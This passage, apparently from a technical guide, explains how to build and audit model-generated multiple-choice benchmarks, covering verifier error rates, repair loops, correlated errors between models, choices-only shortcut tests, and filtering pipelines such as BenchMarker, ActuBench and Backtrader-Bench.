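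RedSage's list checks all three distractors with a single yes-or-no judgment that only one answer is correct, which may be too coarse. One published item is about how the malware SHOTPUT obscures its files. The intended answer is "XOR encoding", and one distractor is "Cryptography". XOR encoding is a very simple form of encryption, so a solver could defend either answer. A verifier that had to explain why each distractor was wrong might have caught the problem.

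Both teams also had people look at the results. Suryanto and colleagues revised their instructions until the verifier's judgments matched their own on sampled items. They report that later random audits confirmed the quality of the test, but they give no error rate. For *ToolSense*, three annotators answered 100 of the items with the tool's description in front of them, and they agreed on every item. This is good evidence that the questions were clear, but it doesn't by itself prove that the recorded keys were right.

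### Repair loops and ActuBench

A builder can discard rejected items, as Hathidara and colleagues did with their multiple-choice questions, or send them through a repair loop. For example, if a verifier rejects "When was output cut?" as ambiguous, the generator might replace it with "In what year did the council cut the plant's output?"

Schmidt built *ActuBench*, published in April 2026, around this kind of loop. The items test actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions, and each one goes through six steps:

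1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode on, turns a learning objective from the international actuarial syllabus into a Wikipedia search. A cheaper model, GPT-5.4 mini, summarises the articles as notes.
2. Claude uses the notes to write a stem, a key and an explanation of why the key is correct.
3. OpenAI's o3 checks the draft for factual errors, ambiguity, missing assumptions and the wrong level of difficulty. If it finds a fault, Claude gets one chance to revise the draft, and o3 checks it again.
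4. Claude Sonnet 4.6, now with reasoning off, writes three distractors and names the misconception or slip behind each.
5. o3 checks for distractors that are duplicates, implausible or accidentally correct. Claude again gets one chance to revise them.
6. The item enters the pool even if it failed a second check, but it carries a flag.

One underlying model wrote both the drafts and the distractors, so the separation is mainly between writer and verifier. Schmidt didn't tell o3 which model had written an item.

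o3 flagged about three in five drafts and just under half of the distractor sets. About three-quarters of the flagged drafts passed after their one repair. Out of 100 drafts, then, roughly 40 passed at once, 45 passed after revision and 15 stayed in the pool with a flag. Limiting repairs to one per stage kept the cost predictable, and keeping the failures made the dataset more complete. Schmidt notes that a study needing only verified items could drop them.

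For the multiple-choice test, Schmidt generated 200 items and kept the 100 that the evaluated models answered worst. Keeping the failed items could matter here, because an item with a real fault is more likely than a sound one to land in the hardest half. If 15% of the pool failed the second check on the draft, about 30 items were flagged. Schmidt doesn't report how many of these are in the final 100. Four models chose the recorded answer on 98 of the 100, so probably few of the recorded answers are wrong. But all four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which also made the verifier and the generator, and o3 itself is one of the four.

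Schmidt doesn't compare o3's verdicts with those of actuaries. In preliminary trials, a model checking its own drafts flagged far fewer than o3 did, and Schmidt takes this as evidence that an independent verifier works better. It may well work better, but a verifier that raises more false alarms would also flag more drafts.

Allowing more repair attempts saves more items, but it also gives a flawed item more chances to pass. Suppose a verifier has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw and the generator never fixes it. If each check is independent, the item has a 36% chance of passing within one repair and a 59% chance within three, the limit Islam and colleagues used.

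The risk is greater when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then check and revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end, and the model had approved them. The models corrected at most 6% of them. Larger models working from text would probably do better, but extra rounds don't guarantee a correction.

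### Validating with answer probabilities

A "pass" verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Wei and colleagues measured that closeness directly, using the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. They gave Phi-2 each surviving question with the options reordered and "None of the above" added at the end. A program then read the probability of each option letter being the model's next word and rescaled the five probabilities to add up to one.

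One method keeps a question only if the model gives one of the original options a probability above 0.9. For example, Phi-2 spread its probability over all five answers to a question about the main cause of mangrove loss, giving at most 0.28, to climate change, so the question would fail. A flat spread can mean that the question is ambiguous, that several options are right, or that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. A builder who adopts the method should also require the most probable option to be the one recorded as correct.

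The last step checked whether each question tested its intended learning objective. For a question $Q$ and an objective $L$, Wei and colleagues calculated

$$\text{relevance}(L, Q) = \log \Pr(Q \mid L) - \log \Pr(Q),$$

which measures how much more likely the model finds the text of the question after reading the objective. They kept a question if its own objective had the highest relevance of the 41 in the course.

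| Step | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | – | 8,200 |
| Format rules and duplicates | 2,157 | 6,043 |
| Answer probability above 0.9 | 2,617 | 3,426 |
| Match with the learning objective | 221 | 3,205 |

Seven science teachers then answered 64 of the final questions, and their majority answer matched Phi-2's on 58. The six disagreements, about 9%, suggest that a model can be very confident and still wrong. With only 64 questions, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. The check on learning objectives did worse. When the teachers saw 32 of the questions with the objectives used to generate them, the majority said that 11 didn't test the objective.

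Gemini 2.5 Pro took the same test and disagreed with the teachers on seven questions. It gave the same answer as Phi-2 on four of them. As a second verifier, Gemini would therefore have caught only two of Phi-2's six apparent errors, although it is a much stronger model from a different company.

The method takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which open models provide. It also favours questions that the verifying model can answer easily, so it suits a school quiz better than a test meant to challenge leading models.

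### What a verifier's mistakes do to a test

A verifier can accept a flawed item or reject a sound one. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are flawed. One verifier catches 80% of the flawed drafts and rejects 10% of the sound ones. A second verifier also rejects 10% of the sound drafts, but it catches only 40% of the flawed ones because it has the same blind spots as the generator.

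| | Catches 80% of flaws | Catches 40% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items rejected | 160 | 80 |
| Sound items rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Items that survive | 760 | 840 |
| Flawed items among the survivors | 40 (5.3%) | 120 (14.3%) |
| Share of rejected items that were sound | 33% | 50% |

In general, if $f$ is the share of drafts with a flaw, $c$ the share of flaws the verifier catches and $r$ the share of sound items it rejects, then

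$$\text{flawed share of survivors} = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-r)}.$$

The weaker verifier has the higher acceptance rate, 84% against 76%, so a high acceptance rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Strictness alone doesn't help. If the first verifier rejected 20% of the sound items and caught no more flawed ones, the flawed share of the accepted items would rise slightly, to 5.9%.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. The weaker verifier gives the right verdict on 800 of the 1,000 drafts, but so would a program that accepted everything. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that SAQUET, a flaw-finding system, was right in 94.1% of 5,149 decisions. But people had found flaws in only 356 of them, so a system that never reported a flaw would have scored 93.1%. A builder should look at the catch rate for each type of flaw instead, since a model may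 find every duplicate and hardly any wrong keys.

The flag rate in *ActuBench* is hard to interpret for the same reason. If o3 catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound drafts, a flag rate of 60% means that about 71% of the drafts were flawed. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags half of the sound drafts, the same rate means that only 25% were flawed.

A better generator makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that verifiers missed more errors when the generator was stronger. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easy to spot. Suppose a better generator halves the number of flawed drafts to 100, but the verifier's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. Then 4.7% of the drafts that pass verification are flawed, barely lower than before.

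### Choosing a verifier

Jin and colleagues found further evidence that a generator shouldn't verify its own items. They gave each of their six models wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for each verifier's leniency and how convincing each writer's errors were, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. This suggests that the verification in *RedSage* and *ToolSense* is weaker than it looks, because the same models wrote and judged the multiple-choice items.

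Choosing a model from another family should help further, but perhaps not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims. If the two models miss a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

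When the judgments were read from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the same activity, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose two verifiers each miss 20% of the flaws, and an item must pass both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.36, about 20 of the 200 flawed drafts pass. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 16, while halving each verifier's miss rate at the original correlation reduces it to eight or nine. A second verifier also rejects more sound items, which is another reason accuracy matters more than model family.

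These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that verifiers from other families helped most. But Lu and colleagues studied answers that another model had written, while Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that neither model wrote. A benchmark verifier judges another model's writing, so the results from Lu and colleagues are probably more relevant. Lu and colleagues also found that the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, even across families.

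Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Adding more verifiers and taking a vote may not fix verification errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

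Hiding the key and having the verifier solve the item again is not enough either. When Jin and colleagues' models had answered wrongly and tried again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. Narrower questions worked better. In one experiment, the model identified the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival one, then looked for that difference without knowing which answer it supported. This caught 24% of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. For the water-plant item, a verifier could answer "What happened at the plant in 2014?" before seeing that 2014 is a distractor.

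Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no human labels, which a benchmark builder could adapt. The builder would give the verifier the same item twice, once with 2011 as the key and once with 2014. If the verifier accepts both, at least one verdict must be wrong. Davidson and colleagues taught models new facts, and those models would fail this test because they accepted both the old answer and the new one. But a verifier that accepts 2014 and rejects 2011 would pass, so the test can expose only some of the errors.

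### Auditing by hand

None of these methods measures how many flawed items remain, so a person has to read a sample, which should include rejected items as well as accepted ones. In the example with 1,000 drafts, suppose an expert reads 100 of the 760 accepted items and finds 5 flawed, then reads 60 of the 240 rejected items and finds 40 flawed and 20 sound. Scaled up, that means about 38 flawed items were accepted and 160 were rejected, so the verifier caught about 81% of the flawed items. If the expert read only accepted items, they could estimate the error rate of the finished test but not how well the verifier worked.

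Reading rejected items can also expose a bad rule, and correcting that one rule could save many good items. Reviewers who read rejected items for *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) disagreed with three of the four rejections made under a rule about vocabulary. The verifier had wrongly treated a patient's age, sex or medical history as unsupported.

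Finding five flawed items among 100 that passed verification would put the true flaw rate between about 2% and 11%. That range excludes the 14.3% left by the weaker verifier but is too wide to compare two good pipelines. At 24 minutes an item, auditing all 160 items would take 64 hours. A builder who doesn't have that much time can plant known errors, such as a changed answer key, and count how many the verifier catches. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and they don't show how often the verifier rejects sound items.

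Models' answers can help reviewers find wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams and sent every question that at most one model had answered correctly for manual review. This exposed two wrong keys, but it can't replace reviewing a random sample, because it misses wrong keys that match the models' own errors.

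Reviewers should solve each item before they see its answer key, and they shouldn't know whether the verifier accepted it. They also need to judge more than correctness. In *VeriMath* (2026), a verifier accepted 94% of model-written school mathematics items, while teachers who reviewed 83 of them passed only about 56%. Most of the answers were correct, but many items were at the wrong level for the pupils or not clear enough for an exam.

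## Testing the answer options for shortcuts and second right answers

An item can pass a verifier's checks and still have options that give away the key. A builder can look for such clues with a choices-only test, which asks a model to pick the key without seeing the question. A model that does much better than chance must have found useful information in the options. A distractor that is also correct lowers the scores of good solvers who choose it. A test with both faults can still produce an ordinary average score, so a builder has to check for each one separately.

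### What a model can work out without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. All 12 beat random guessing. GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 55.7% of the items in ARC, a school science test where guessing would score about 25%.

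Balepur and colleagues read 180 samples of written reasoning from three models to see how the models got such scores, which researchers have usually taken as evidence of shortcuts. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, or guessed the question and answered it. When a model guessed the question and picked the correct answer, its guess had the same meaning as the real ARC question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option.

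A model's written reasoning can show a builder what to repair, though it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given the options without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine, reasoning that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

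The result is easier to interpret when the answer depends on a passage and the passage is hidden too. A solver could guess from the water-plant item's four options (falling groundwater, lower water use, pump repairs and energy costs) that the question is why a plant cut its output. It still couldn't tell which was the real reason, just as RoBERTa usually couldn't answer OneStopQA's questions with the passages hidden. If solvers regularly picked the groundwater option, they would have to be relying on its wording or on common knowledge.

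A clue in the options does no harm if models ignore it when they see the whole item. Balepur and colleagues' position paper on multiple-choice testing describes a way to check this with a contrast set, which pairs two questions that have the same options but different correct answers. For example, the options 1998, 2011 and 2014 suit both "In what year did the council cut the plant's output?" and "In what year did engineers repair the plant's pumps?" A model that ignores the question will give the same answer to both and get at most one right.

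### The three flaws that BenchMarker looks for

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, ACL 2026) turned the guessed question into an automatic check. The toolkit uses language models as judges to find three kinds of flaw.

An item is contaminated if it is available online, where a model may have been trained on it. To check for this, a program searches the web for the stem and key, and a judge decides whether any page contains the item itself rather than only the relevant fact.

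BenchMarker also checks for shortcuts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see only the answer options, pick one, and then guess what the question was. BenchMarker flags the item if, by majority vote, the models pick the correct option but their guess doesn't match the real question. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and the can is correct. BenchMarker flags the item if the models pick the can because it is the only drink, but not if they notice that the other three are hard to recycle and infer that the question is about recycling.

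The third kind of flaw is a writing error. The toolkit uses 19 rules from Marie Tarrant and colleagues' 2006 study of nursing exams. A judge checks each question against one rule at a time, using three good and three bad examples.

| Subject | Rules | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask one focused question; state the whole problem in the stem; use clear language; leave out unnecessary information; avoid negative wording such as "except"; avoid blanks to fill in | "What are social?" |
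| Clues to the key | Give the options the same grammatical form and make them fit the stem; keep their lengths similar; don't repeat words from the stem in the key; don't let logic alone reveal the key; don't build the key from elements that recur in the distractors | "Who has blood and parents?", where "person" is the only option that could have parents |
| Truth of the options | Have exactly one best answer; make every distractor plausible | A probability of 1.5 |
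| Wording and layout of the options | Avoid absolute terms unless they are accurate; avoid vague terms such as "often"; put numbers in ascending order; avoid "A and B only", "all of the above" and "none of the above" | Lengths in the order 18, 22, 20, 30 and 28 cm |

A total count of violations is a rough measure of quality because the rules vary greatly in importance. Numbers in the wrong order count as one violation, and so does a second right answer. Some builders also break a rule on purpose, as Islam and colleagues did with "None of the above". A builder will learn more from the results for each rule.

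### How well the judges agree with people

Balepur and colleagues used 8,042 human labels to test the judges. They made 3,919 themselves, on items from AI benchmarks, and took the other 4,123 from an earlier study of student exams. A second researcher relabelled a sample of the benchmark items and agreed with the original labels at least 84% of the time.

Raw agreement is misleading when flaws are rare, as it was for SAQUET. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

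$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judge and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. In the shortcut sample, people flagged about 36% of the items. A judge that flagged 36% at random would agree with them 54% of the time, since $0.36^2 + 0.64^2 \approx 0.54$. GPT-5 agreed with them 82% of the time, so its kappa is $(0.82 - 0.54)/(1 - 0.54) \approx 0.61$.

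| Flaw | Best general-purpose judge | Agreement with people | Agreement if it never reported a flaw | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Writing errors in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

The agreement is moderate, high enough to compare whole benchmarks but too low to delete items automatically. For shortcuts, people judged only whether the guessed question matched the real one, so the agreement figure doesn't measure whether the model had used a shortcut. The contamination check raised few false alarms, but its published scores imply that it found only a little over half of the items that people found online.

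In their audit, Balepur and colleagues checked each writing rule with the model that agreed best with people on that rule. Anyone on a smaller budget could use Gemini 2.5 Flash for all 19 rules. It reached a kappa of 0.47 on AI benchmarks at about a quarter of the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the audit found

The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. All of its flaw rates are predictions by the judges, so small differences between benchmarks mean little.

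The correction for guessed questions made the biggest difference on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The models picked the key without seeing the question on 83% of its items. After BenchMarker excluded the items where the models had guessed the question from the options, the shortcut rate fell to 6%. This makes sense because it is easy to guess the question from, for example, a set of options about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

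However, 6% may be too low. The models guess the question after they choose an option, so a model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink and then write a question about recycling to fit. The toolkit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that has seen an item may remember the question instead of working it out. Lucky guesses raise the estimate, because a model that picks the key at random is unlikely to guess the question as well. They matter more on tests with fewer options, such as SocialIQA, a test of social common sense that has only three options and the highest shortcut rate in the audit (23%).

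Writing errors were far more common than shortcuts. In seven of the benchmarks, at least 90% of the items broke two or more writing rules, which Tarrant and colleagues considered enough to make an exam question unacceptable. The average item in HellaSwag, which combines human-written endings with model-written ones, broke about eight rules. Exam questions had fewer writing errors but appeared online more often, partly because students share them as study aids.

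Ten models then took the tests. Their average accuracy was lower on items with two or more errors than on the rest in all 11 benchmarks that had both groups. HellaSwag allowed no comparison because all its items had two or more errors. Across all the benchmarks, accuracy averaged 75% on items with two or more errors and 83% on the rest.

| Benchmark | Source of the items | Items with two or more errors | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on the rest |
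|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | Student exams | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| ARC | Student exams | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| MMLU | Student exams | 64% | 77% | 83% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts working with models | 77% | 45% | 57% |
| SocialIQA | Crowd workers | 95% | 79% | 97% |
| TruthfulQA | Researchers | 97% | 77% | 93% |

The errors probably cause some of this gap, since an unclear question or a second right answer can lead a model to miss a question it would otherwise get right. But the two groups contain different items, and the flawed ones may also cover harder material. The last two rows are especially uncertain because so few of the items had one error or none. For TruthfulQA, the comparison group has only about a dozen questions.

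Removing the items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. But when the researchers removed the same number of items at random, Gemini averaged second place and Claude third, so writing errors seem to account for about one place of each model's move. Gemini models also judged 12 of the 19 rules, so they helped to choose the items on which Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts didn't change the order.

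### Repairs that introduce new errors

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU whose developers used a language model to increase the number of options from four to as many as ten. The ten models averaged 63% on it and 79% on the original. But BenchMarker's judges found an implausible option in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 7% of MMLU items, and a distractor that was also correct in 22%, compared with 10%.

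One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after the atom emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and a model added the distractor "does not change". Both mean the same thing, so a solver that works out the physics correctly still has to guess which one the builder marked correct.

These figures don't necessarily show that the model wrote worse distractors than people did. With three distractors per item, a rate of 10% means that about 3.5% of individual distractors are correct, if the errors are independent. At the same rate, nine distractors would give

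$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

of items a second right answer, which is more than the judges found. The same calculation predicts implausible options in about 20% of items, compared with the 17% they found. MMLU-Pro also changed some of the questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the sheer number of distractors could explain both increases.

GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag filtered to remove faulty items, had a similar problem. The share of items with more than one right answer fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with large differences in option length fell from 52% to 43%. But the share with inconsistent grammar rose from 68% to 79%, perhaps because the automatic filter didn't check for it.

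Rewriting the items individually didn't solve the problem either. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to correct questions from TruthfulQA, and gave them lists of the errors in those questions. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had at least one new error. A repair loop should therefore recheck every rule, including those an item passed the first time.

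### D-GEN's two tests of generated distractors

A builder can also test a distractor generator as a whole by using it to replace the distractors in an existing benchmark. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to write distractors from a question and its correct answer, then used it to replace all the wrong options in MMLU.

They first tested whether models kept the same ranking with the new distractors. They ran 21 models on both versions, with and without worked examples in the prompt, which gave 42 sets of results. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, where 1 means identical order. Kendall's tau, which compares the results pair by pair, was 0.94, so about 97% of the pairs were in the same order. Scores averaged five points lower with the new distractors.

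This is a good result, but it was fairly easy to achieve with models whose scores on the original MMLU ranged from about 24% to 80%. Distractors would have to be very poor to reverse a gap of that size. The ranking can also stay the same when some distractors are correct, because the fault may lower every model's score by about the same amount.

The second test looked at how three models spread their confidence over the options. If a model gives option $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the entropy of its answer is

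$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

With four options, entropy is 0 when the model assigns all its probability to one answer and 2 when it assigns equal probability to all four. More plausible distractors should raise entropy. Byun and Choi compared the original and generated distractors for three models in four subject areas. Entropy was slightly higher with the generated distractors in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which fits the lower scores, but only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant.

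Entropy can't distinguish a tempting wrong answer from a second right one. A model that gives the key 97% and the other three options 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. If it splits its confidence equally between "zero" and "does not change", the entropy rises to 1 bit, which makes the faulty distractor look like an excellent one.

Human ratings showed more clearly where the generator failed. Byun and Choi also tried it on seven other kinds of task, and people rated the distractors from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including how clearly wrong they were. On this measure, mathematics scored 5.00 and common-sense questions 3.76. One question asked for a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do an assignment. The key was "She made up an excuse", but the distractors included "She did not turn in her homework" and "She got in trouble", which are at least as plausible. When the key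 was "all of these", the generator sometimes wrote a false option, which made the key wrong.

GPT-4o was an unreliable substitute for the human raters. It gave 123 distractors a low score, 32 of them because they were incorrect, which is what a distractor should be. Asking a model judge whether an option could be a right answer is better than asking it to rate the option's quality, which leaves room for this confusion.

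Both of D-GEN's automatic tests need a benchmark that already has good distractors, so they can help a builder choose a generator but can't check the options in a completely new benchmark.

### Checking the options in a new test

For a new test, a builder can run four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Shuffle the positions.** Models may favour certain letters or positions, and a generator may put the key in the same place too often. Numbers are an exception, since the writing rules put them in ascending order. For these, a program should check whether the key is too often the smallest, the largest or in the middle. In the finance item about a payment of 1,000, the key of 907.03 is the smallest of the four numbers, which is fine once but not in every item.

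2. **Compare the lengths.** If an item has four options, the key should be the longest about a quarter of the time. In a test of 1,000 items, chance alone would rarely take that figure outside 22% to 28%. Length was one of the clues in SUREON's original options. Balepur and colleagues recommend using the same writer and method for the key and the distractors, and a generator can do this by rewriting the key in the same style as the wrong options.

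3. **Run the choices-only test.** The builder should give several models the options in different orders, with the question and any passage hidden. If four models guessed independently among four options, all of them would pick the key on only about four items in 1,000, so a much larger number suggests a clue. Each model should write down its guess at the question before it picks an option, so that it can't invent a question to fit its choice. A person can then read the reasoning for the flagged items and replace any option that stands out, as the car engine did.

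4. **Ask a solver to defend each distractor.** The solver sees the question and one distractor, without the key, and makes the best case that the distractor is correct. A verifier or a person then decides whether the argument holds. For "does not change", the defence is easy, since a change of zero is no change. A capable model can argue for almost anything, so a good defence should send the item to a person instead of removing it automatically.

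A distractor that fails the last check needs a replacement, and the replacement has to go through all four checks, because it may be longer than the other options or make the key stand out in a new way.

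## Discarded items and how filtering changes a test

Some drafted items still have a fault after repair, and others are sound but too easy to be useful. A builder can discard such an item, try another repair, or keep it and flag it. Discarding items makes the test smaller and can also change its mix of topics, its difficulty and its accuracy.

### When to discard, repair or flag

Discarding a bad item makes sense when drafts are cheap. A question in *OKBench* cost less than a fifth of a cent, so paying an expert to fix a bad one would be a waste. Repair is better for an item that took an expert hours to write, or for the only item on a topic.

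For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six physics benchmarks. They repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and excluded only one. A question in another benchmark, CritPt, required finding the lowest energy of a magnetic system but left out the energy formula. Physicists write that formula in two ways, and the resulting answers differ by a factor of four. Adding the formula gave the question a single answer without changing how hard the physics was.

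Repair can also save most of a flawed test. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, reviewers confirmed 668 items as correct and repaired another 1,143. Without the repaired items, the revised test would have been a little over a third of its size.

Flagging an item rather than discarding it makes sense when it is unclear whether the item is faulty, or when the test's threshold for rejection may change. Schmidt kept failed items in *ActuBench* and flagged them. Flagged items should stay out of the main score by default, because later users may overlook the flag.

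Flags are also useful after release, when changing an item would make old and new scores hard to compare. Reviewers of *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how models handle misleading text, found one faulty item after the release was final and left it in place. *ARCH-B* keeps each released version fixed and makes corrections in a new version with a list of changes.

### Counting losses by stage

Readers can judge how selective the process was if the builder publishes the number of items discarded at each stage. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGenBench, which tests whether a model can turn software code or long documents into a "skill", a reusable package of instructions that another model then follows.

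A pipeline generates the tasks, and a strong model such as GPT-5 attempts each one without the source material, then with it. A task goes back for revision if the model passes at least 20% of the time without the material, or at least 50% of the time with it. The pipeline then writes a reference skill for each remaining task. If the model still fails a task with that skill, the task goes back as unrealistic or too hard.

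People then inspected 678 candidates by hand and kept 187, or 27.6%. A candidate had to meet all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Moderate difficulty | The task is too easy, unrealistic or ambiguous |
| Clear specification | The output format is missing, or two requirements conflict |
| Measurable result | Scoring the answer takes subjective judgment |
| Sufficient coverage | The test cases include only ordinary inputs |
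| Sound test cases | The materials leak the answer, or the expected outputs are inconsistent |

Reviewers sent repairable tasks back to the pipeline and discarded the rest. The low acceptance rate suggests that the automatic checks missed many problems, but it could also mean that the reviewers were strict. A count of rejections for each criterion would help to tell these explanations apart.

*ARCH-B*, in which models match photographs of buildings with plans and drawings, describes its screening by four models in more detail. Two people reviewed each question that at most two of the models answered correctly.

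| Screening models that were right | Drafts | Kept in the final test | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four | 1,187 | 0 | 0% |
| Two | 610 | 244 | 40% |
| One | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| None | 147 | 33 | 22% |
| All drafts | 2,200 | 354 | 16% |

Questions that all four models missed were about half as likely to survive the review as those that two models answered correctly. Some questions were removed to balance the question types, but the pattern suggests that faults were more common among the questions that looked hardest.

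### Backtrader-Bench: two solvers and a program

A solver can remove easy items, and a better-equipped solver can confirm that the remaining ones have an answer. Zhao and Raissi (2026), in *Backtrader-Bench*, combined these checks in a benchmark about backtests, which apply a trading strategy to past prices to find out how it would have performed. The questions require Backtrader, a software library for running such tests. A typical question asks for the final value of an account. Each attempt to produce a question has up to seven steps:

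1. GPT-5.5 writes a question and a program that computes the answer. It also sees the results of earlier attempts, so that it can avoid repeating easy questions.
2. The pipeline runs the program, and the output becomes the key. If the program fails or takes longer than two minutes, the pipeline discards the question.
3. The pipeline reruns the program with different inputs, such as other dates or commission rates, and uses the results as distractors. If there are too few different results, it raises or lowers the key by 10% or 20% instead.
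4. A format check confirms that the question has four options and one key.
5. GPT-5.4 tries to answer without any tools. If it succeeds, the pipeline discards the question as too easy.
6. GPT-5.4 tries the remaining questions again, this time with permission to write and run code. If it succeeds, the question enters the test.
7. If GPT-5.4 fails both times, a person decides whether the question is hard or malformed.

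Shi and colleagues also used code to compute answer keys, but they reviewed each template's code by hand. Here a model writes a new program for every question, which makes the sixth step important. If a solver reads only the question, writes its own program and gets the same answer, that is some evidence that the wording is complete. It is weaker evidence that the code is correct, since two OpenAI models could misuse the library in the same way. The solver can also guess when its result matches none of the options.

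Of 100 attempts, 98 produced well-formed questions. The solver without tools answered 60 of these, and the solver with tools answered the other 38, so no question reached the human reviewer.

The easiness filter probably discarded some hard questions too. With four options, a solver guessing at random picks the key a quarter of the time. If GPT-5.4 guessed at random on every question it couldn't work out, the 38 remaining questions would be three-quarters of about 51 such questions. The other 13 would be among the 60 discarded as "easy". Repeating the trial with the options in different orders would keep most of those 13 in the test.

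Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still scored 60.5% on the 38 questions, while five of the 11 models scored between 16% and 29%. Zhao and Raissi conclude that the questions' difficulty depends on which model was used to filter them. All 11 models scored lower on these questions than on a separate set of 30 built from templates, but the two sets differ in content as well as in filtering. Scores also varied between runs, with Claude Opus 4.7 getting 68.4% in one and 52.6% in another.

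### NVIDIA's easiness and hallucination filters

NVIDIA's software for building multiple-choice tests from a user's documents uses a similar pair of filters. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Tuning for Benchmarks*, the easiness filter gives a model the question without the source passage, while the hallucination filter includes the passage. "Hallucination" here means that the recorded answer may lack support.

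Each filter can use several models. The software calculates the share of models that chose the recorded answer and compares it with a threshold. In the sample settings in NVIDIA's *Easiness and Hallucination Filtering*, an item counts as easy if more than 80% of the models choose the key without the passage. It counts as a suspected hallucination if fewer than 50% choose the key with the passage. With one model in each filter, the possible results are:

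| Without the passage | With the passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The item is easy, or the options give away the key |
| Wrong | Right | The item depends on the passage |
| Wrong | Wrong | The key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the item is very hard |
| Right | Wrong | The first answer was a guess, or the passage is confusing |

The effect of the thresholds depends on the number of models. With one model, as in the sample settings, a single answer decides each flag. With five, all must answer correctly without the passage before the filter marks an item as easy, because four correct answers give exactly 80%, which isn't above the threshold. NVIDIA advises builders to revisit the thresholds when they add models, and to filter with a different model family if the generator would otherwise be the main filter.

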